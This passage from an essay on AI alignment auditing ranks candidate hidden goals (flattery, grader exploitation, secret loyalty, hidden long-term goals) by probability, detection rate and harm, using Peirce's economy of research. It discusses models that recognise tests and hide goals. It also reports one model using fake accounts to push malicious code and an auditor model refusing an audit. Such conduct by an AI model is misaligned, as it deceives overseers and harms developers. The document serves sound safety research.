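A model that realises it is being tested may behave well for that reason alone. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a certain harmful goal, and her test would detect such a goal 80 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. A clean result lowers the probability to about 2 per cent. If the model recognises the test half the time and then hides the goal, the detection rate falls to 40 per cent, and a clean result lowers the probability only to about 6 per cent. If the model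 always recognises the test and hides the goal, a clean result leaves the probability at 10 per cent.

Repeating a test does not help if the model recognises it every time, so auditors have to make the test more convincing. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) compares automated auditors given transcripts, a real codebase or no background material, and scores each audit for how realistic it was and how aware the target seemed of being evaluated. It warns that results can be sensitive to the context the auditor is given. One auditor, GPT-5.6, refused to audit for compliance with harmful requests unless it had the real code, so those comparisons could not be completed.

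Experts who have seen the same results can also disagree about whether a model knew it was being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports on an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The newer models might have had better training, or they might have recognised that they were being evaluated. Recognition would be the more likely explanation if they behaved worse as the tests became more realistic, while continued good behaviour would favour better training, but only to the extent that the models had not recognised those tests too.

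## Ranking candidate goals for an audit

The auditor of the flattering model now has 100 hours to investigate four candidate goals. The model may want to please users or to exploit the grader that scored it in training. It may be secretly loyal to a third party, such as a company or government, or it may have a hidden long-term goal of its own. She can rank these candidates by assigning each a probability, a detection rate, a harm weight and the number of hours needed to test it. This method applies the economy of research to auditing, but it is not an established auditing procedure, and all the numbers in the example are invented.

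### Four candidates and 100 hours

The harm weight measures how bad it would be to release a model with that goal. Only the ratios between the weights matter. The expected harm that the test lets the developer prevent is the probability that the model has the goal, multiplied by the detection rate and the harm weight. This assumes that finding a goal in time prevents all of its harm.

| Candidate goal | Probability | Detection rate | Harm weight | Cost in hours | Value of test | Value per hour |
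|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasing users | 0.30 | 0.9 | 2 | 5 | 0.54 | 0.108 |
| Exploiting the grader | 0.25 | 0.7 | 4 | 20 | 0.70 | 0.035 |
| Secret loyalty | 0.02 | 0.5 | 50 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.013 |
| Hidden long-term goal | 0.03 | 0.2 | 100 | 80 | 0.60 | 0.008 |

The four values are close together, but the longest test takes 16 times as many hours as the shortest. If the auditor chose by value alone, she would test for grader exploitation and then for the hidden goal, which would use all 100 hours for a total value of 1.30. If she chose by value per hour, she would run every test except the one for the hidden goal, which would take 65 hours for a total of 1.74. No combination of tests that fits in 100 hours has a higher total value.

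The probabilities add up to only 0.60 because the model may have none of these goals. It may also have more than one, so finding one goal does not end the audit.

The order of the three tests doesn't affect the total if the auditor finishes them all, but it matters if the developer brings the release forward. After 25 hours, an auditor who started with the quickest test would have finished two tests, worth 1.24 in total, while one who started with the test for a secret loyalty would have finished none.

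### A better test or a better order

The hidden goal has the largest expected harm of the four, at 0.03 × 100 = 3, but its test has a detection rate of only 0.2. If a better tool raised that rate above about 0.35, the tests for grader exploitation and the hidden goal would together be worth more than 1.74 and become the best use of the 100 hours. At a rate of 0.5 they would be worth 2.20, more than any combination of the original tests could achieve in that time.

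But she would have to get the tool from someone else, because those two tests leave her no time to build one. If she built it herself, she could spend up to 15 hours on it and still test for the hidden goal and for pleasing users. The new tool would then need a detection rate above 0.40 to beat the original plan.

Auditors can try out tools without running a full audit each time. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of their 56 models for developing tools, and quickly checked whether a tool's output was informative before they ran complete investigations. Auditors may still not get the improvement they need, because these tools hardly helped on the hardest models, and a model with a carefully hidden goal would probably resemble those.

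Shortening a test can help as much as making it more sensitive. If the test for the hidden goal took 35 hours instead of 80, all four tests would fit the budget, for a total of 2.34.

The plan is also sensitive to her guesses. If she has underestimated the probability, the detection rate or the harm weight of the hidden goal by a factor of 1.73, she should switch to the tests for grader exploitation and the hidden goal. Nobody can estimate the probability of a hidden goal that accurately. The detection rate of 0.5 for the secret loyalty may also be much too high. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) seldom detected the loyalties they had planted, even when the auditor knew whom the loyalty favoured. At a rate of 0.05, that test would be worth 0.05, and she would do better to spend its 40 hours on something else.

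The first two places in the queue are much less likely to change. The test for pleasing users is worth three times as much per hour as the next one, so she can start on it while still arguing with colleagues about the rest.

### Caution, breadth and incomplexity

Peirce's three qualities suggest uses for the 35 hours that the plan leaves over.

Caution means splitting the hidden-goal hypothesis into its three parts: the model behaves differently when it thinks nobody is watching, it pursues the same thing across separate tasks, and its developers did not intend that thing. The auditor could check the first part alone in 15 hours. Suppose she would find a difference in behaviour in 40 per cent of models with a hidden goal and, for harmless reasons, in 10 per cent of models without one. Finding a difference would raise the probability of a hidden goal from 3 to 11 per cent, and the 80-hour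 test would then be worth 2.2. She would have 85 hours left, exactly enough for that test and the one for pleasing users. If she found no difference, the probability would drop to 2 per cent and she would return to her original three tests.

This plan is worth 1.85 on average, compared with 1.74. The gain is small because she would find a difference only 11 per cent of the time. The check also works only if the model believes that nobody is watching, which is the kind of background assumption that worried Duhem.

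For breadth, she would choose a test that bears on several candidates. She might spend 30 hours searching the training data and the grader's scores for anything that could have taught the model a bad goal. Suppose this search would reveal grader exploitation at a rate of 0.5, a secret loyalty at 0.4 and a hidden goal at 0.05. Each rate is lower than that of the specialised test for that goal, but the search is worth 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.15, or 1.05. If she also ran her original three tests, and the four tests' misses were independent, the total would be 2.24 in 95 hours. The search would add 0.50 for 30 hours, while the check for unobserved behaviour would add 0.11 for 15.

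The search has a weakness that the table does not show. Evidence that the grader rewarded flattery would not distinguish between the first two candidates, so she might need the specialised tests anyway before the developer could fix the problem. Peirce told historians that one reason to prefer a hypothesis is that most of the work of testing it has to be done anyway in testing another (CP 7.230). Here, for example, the conversations she collects to test for flattery may also show whether the model favours a particular company.

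To apply the criterion of incomplexity, the auditor would start with the simplest hypothesis, that the model praises people who seem to want praise, and see what it leaves unexplained. Suppose this hypothesis predicts praise in 80 per cent of conversations with users who want it and 20 per cent of conversations with users who ask for frankness, whatever the subject. She finds that this holds for poems, essays and business plans. But the model praises work from one particular company 70 per cent of the time, even when users ask for frankness.

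That exception is more useful than the confirmation. If a secretly loyal model would produce such an exception 60 per cent of the time and any other model 3 per cent of the time, the probability of a secret loyalty rises from 2 to 29 per cent. Testing for a secret loyalty is then worth about 7.2, or 0.18 per hour, more than any test in the original table. If she had begun with an account that allowed a different rate of praise for every subject, it would have fitted all the results and she might not have noticed the exception.

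### Why harm belongs in the sum

Peirce's 1879 theory assumes that the aim of research is to find the truth. If the auditor cared only about that, she would weight every goal equally and count how many she could expect to identify. The tests for pleasing users and exploiting the grader would add 0.27 and 0.175 to that count, and the test for a secret loyalty would add 0.01. She would have no good reason to run the loyalty test, which would take 40 hours and raise her total by 2 per cent.

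An audit has a different purpose, which is to help somebody decide by a certain date whether to release the model, retrain it or restrict what it can do. Peirce said that his rules for choosing hypotheses applied only to science, where a conclusion may take generations to establish, and not to a person who has to work hastily because she needs a practical basis for present action (CP 7.163). An auditor is mostly in that person's position. If she overlooks it, a model's loyalty to a foreign government could do far more damage before anyone noticed than flattery that gives users bad advice about their poems.

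The harm weight plays the same part as the constant h in Peirce's Note, which measures how expensive waste is. A contractor can look up the price of pipe, but the harm from a secret loyalty has no market price.

The weights also depend on whose harm the auditor counts. A post on the security blog Shostack + Friends notes that much academic work on language model security has focused on the theft of models. Theft is a priority for the companies that create the models, but perhaps matters less than a model helping to plan a mass shooting. The post recommends stating the scheme for setting priorities and testing whether raters apply it consistently. Two auditors could therefore fill in the table separately before they compare answers. If one gives the hidden goal a weight of 100 and the other gives it 200, their disagreement affects the plan, because the plan changes at a weight of about 173.

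### When a large harm weight takes over

A big enough harm weight can outweigh every other number in the table. If the auditor raised a hidden goal's harm weight tenfold, to 1,000, its test would be worth 6.0, more than three times as much as the other tests combined. Anyone could therefore control the audit by imagining a worse disaster. A goal with a probability of one in a million would be tested first if it were assigned a harm weight in the billions.

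One reply is that a finding has practical value only if it could change a decision. Suppose the developer could delay the release and retrain the model, which would remove the hidden goal but count as a loss of 5 on the same scale as the harm weights. At the original weight of 100, the expected harm of releasing the model is 3, which is less than 5, so without a test the developer should release it. A positive test, which happens 0.6 per cent of the time, would change that decision and avoid a net loss of 95 (100 − 5). The test is therefore worth 0.006 × 95 = 0.57, close to the 0.60 in the table.

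At a weight of 1,000 the expected harm is 30, so the developer should delay the release without waiting for a test. A clean result would lower the probability of the hidden goal only from 3 to 2.4 per cent. The expected harm would then be 24, and the developer should still delay. Because the test could not change the decision, it has no value, although the simple product gives it a value of 6.0.

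| Harm weight of hidden goal | Best decision without a test | Simple product | Value of test to the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Release | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 167 | Nearly balanced | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 200 | Delay | 1.20 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | Delay | 6.00 | 0 |

The value of the test peaks at about 0.97 and falls to zero at a harm weight of about 207. In general, a test can't be worth more than the cost of the precaution the developer could take without it. Raising the harm weight therefore makes the test more valuable only up to a point, and a very large weight favors taking the precaution without testing.

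False alarms also limit the value of testing far-fetched candidates. If a goal has a probability of one in a million, and its test has a detection rate of 0.5 and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, a positive result raises the probability only to about one in 20,000. The hours spent on the test are wasted unless the developer would act on odds like that.

This reply assumes that the developer would delay the release because of an estimate alone. A company under commercial pressure might ignore an estimated 3 per cent chance of disaster but stop when an auditor produced a transcript of the model plotting. For that company, a finding changes the decision however large the harm weight is, so the simple product is roughly right. The auditor should therefore ask beforehand what the developer would do after each result. If the developer would release the model whatever the audit found, she should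 spend the hours on another candidate.

### Hours for goals not on the list

The formula allocates hours only to goals in the table, so a goal that nobody has thought of gets none. The list may well be incomplete, as Penzias and Wilson's was.

By a rough estimate, open-ended search can be about as valuable per hour as the tests on the list. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the model has some unlisted goal, with an average harm weight of 20, and that 35 hours of exploring would have a one-in-five chance of finding it. The search is then worth 0.40, or 0.011 per hour, nearly as much as the test for a secret loyalty. These numbers are even less reliable than the others, because the auditor is guessing about goals she cannot describe. She would do better to reserve a fixed share of the budget for the search at the start than to rank it against candidates whose numbers look more precise.

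Some of those hours should come early, because a candidate found in the first ten hours can still join the queue for testing, while one found in the last ten can only be suggested in the report. A search that always comes last is also the first thing cut when another test overruns.

The open search has to cover more than the goals already on the list. Petri, the automated auditing program, can explore a model without being told what to look for, but Sheshadri and colleagues point out that its default instructions cover a fairly narrow set of scenarios, largely opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. An auditor who ran only those would be testing for the hidden goal again. She could instead read a random sample of ordinary conversations, or ask a colleague who has not seen the list to look for anything odd.

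Test results may suggest that the list of candidate goals is incomplete. Bou and colleagues estimate a range of weights for a model's features. If the range widens as evidence arrives, they treat this as a warning that the data conflict or that the auditor has described the possible goals wrongly. They also suggest adding irrelevant keywords to prompts, which should make the estimate less certain. If it becomes more certain instead, it probably relies on a shortcut.

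Finding a behaviour in an open-ended search gives little evidence of how often it occurs. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic advises caution about its own frequency estimates, because it was deliberately searching for interesting failures and often used details tailored to particular models. A different model might seem safer only because nobody had found the setup that would make it fail. Anthropic then asks whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use, and whether the model would behave the same way outside an audit. In the worked case, the auditor should treat a strange transcript as a reason to add a row to the table, then estimate the row's numbers separately.

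### How developers and outside auditors set priorities

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 explains why the company treats sabotage by AI models as a priority. It describes the harm weight and the probability in words instead of numbers. The possible harm is in the range of the worst risks Anthropic worries about, and it is at least plausible if models become about as capable as the company's own research scientists. Anthropic also expects to gain early experience with problems it will meet when addressing other risks, which Peirce would have counted as an effect on other projects.

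The report concentrates on coherent misaligned goals, dangerous goals that a model pursues consistently across many situations. If Anthropic can make a strong case that the model has none, the model is unlikely to be systematically resisting its tests, and the other threats become simpler to rule out. The worked case leaves out this benefit because it values each test separately. A model with a hidden goal could also fake its answers in the tests for flattery and loyalty, so the test for the hidden goal deserves a value above 0.60. How far above depends on its detection rate, because a test that lowers the probability from 3 to 2.4 per cent does little to make the other results trustworthy.

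An auditor could fill in the probability column using the kinds of background evidence Anthropic starts from. Earlier models were widely used without showing signs of such goals. When Anthropic's researchers tried to train misaligned models, small changes to the normal training did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. The company also had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each training environment from 0 to 100 for how far it might encourage a model to seek power, and no rating was above 18. An auditor should hesitate to rely on these ratings alone, since the model was judging its successor's training. Anthropic says the argument from earlier models works only when the new model is similar in training and not much more capable.

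Another way to estimate a probability is to break a threat into steps. *Threat Analysis to Identify Priorities*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, does this for an AI system that manipulates the decision about its own deployment. The talk gives each step a likelihood, based on a test, an experiment or an expert's opinion, and combines these likelihoods. It compares the result with a risk tolerance, which in the example is less than 1 per cent.

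Multiplying the likelihoods of the steps can mislead if the steps are related. Three independent steps with a 20 per cent chance each have a combined chance of 0.8 per cent, just inside the tolerance. If the first step makes each of the others 50 per cent likely, the combined chance is 5 per cent, which is outside it. An auditor can also use a tolerance to decide which threats are unacceptable, but not which of them to test first.

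Companies make some of these choices before anyone has a particular goal in mind. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) asks whether auditors should cover risks from the model, such as dangerous capabilities, from the surrounding system, such as access controls, or from governance, such as weak oversight by the board. It also asks whether audits should be done in regular cycles, continuously or ad hoc. An auditor with only an annual cycle would have no time set aside to investigate a suspicion that arose between audits.

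OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) divides the work among three methods: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring of models during training and use, and adversarial audits, in which auditors try to provoke bad behaviour. The fixed tests correspond to the rows of the table, and the other two methods can reveal problems the table doesn't list.

In November 2026 OpenAI also brought in four outside organisations, each to study a different question. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own tests. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it will spend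 six weeks testing how well they capture deception, manipulation and the exploitation of graders. This corresponds to checking the detection rates in the worked case, which affect every plan that relies on them.

### Low priority is not clearance

Suppose the auditor runs her three tests and finds nothing. If the tests never raise false alarms and the candidates are independent, the remaining probabilities and expected harm are as follows.

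| Candidate goal | Probability before | Probability after | Expected harm remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasing users | 30% | 4.1% | 0.08 |
| Exploiting the grader | 25% | 9.1% | 0.36 |
| Secret loyalty | 2% | 1.0% | 0.51 |
| Hidden long-term goal (not tested) | 3% | 3.0% | 3.00 |

About three quarters of the remaining harm comes from the candidate she did not test. She ranked it last because its test was weak and needed a lot of resources, but neither makes the goal less likely. If the developer read "no misaligned goals found" and relaxed its safeguards, it would be treating an untested goal as ruled out.

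A test that finds no sign of a candidate goal may not rule it out. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, its main disagreement was about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment. METR thought that the model might have recognised some of the tests, and it noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. It concluded that there might be other similar, undetected behaviours. The missed misbehaviour shows that the detection rate for faults of that kind is below 1.

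A report can also analyze a threat and then leave it out of the conclusion. Anthropic's risk report on its Mythos model discussed how misalignment might spread from one part of a model's deployment to others. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* largely agrees with that discussion but objects that no later section, including the overall risk assessment, referred to it.

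An untested candidate goal therefore calls for precautions that don't depend on a test, such as monitoring the model more closely or giving it fewer permissions. Anthropic takes this approach to what it calls context-dependent misalignment, in which a model adopts a dangerous goal only in a narrow set of situations. It admits that its case against this kind of misalignment is weaker than its case against coherent goals, and it relies on safeguards to manage the remaining risk. It rates the overall risk "very low but not negligible".

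Auditors can publish what they did not test and why. Apollo Research has promised that its reports on OpenAI will include the questions it could not assess, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Transluce will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI granted or refused, and how this affected its conclusions. But Transluce's agreement with OpenAI prevents it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
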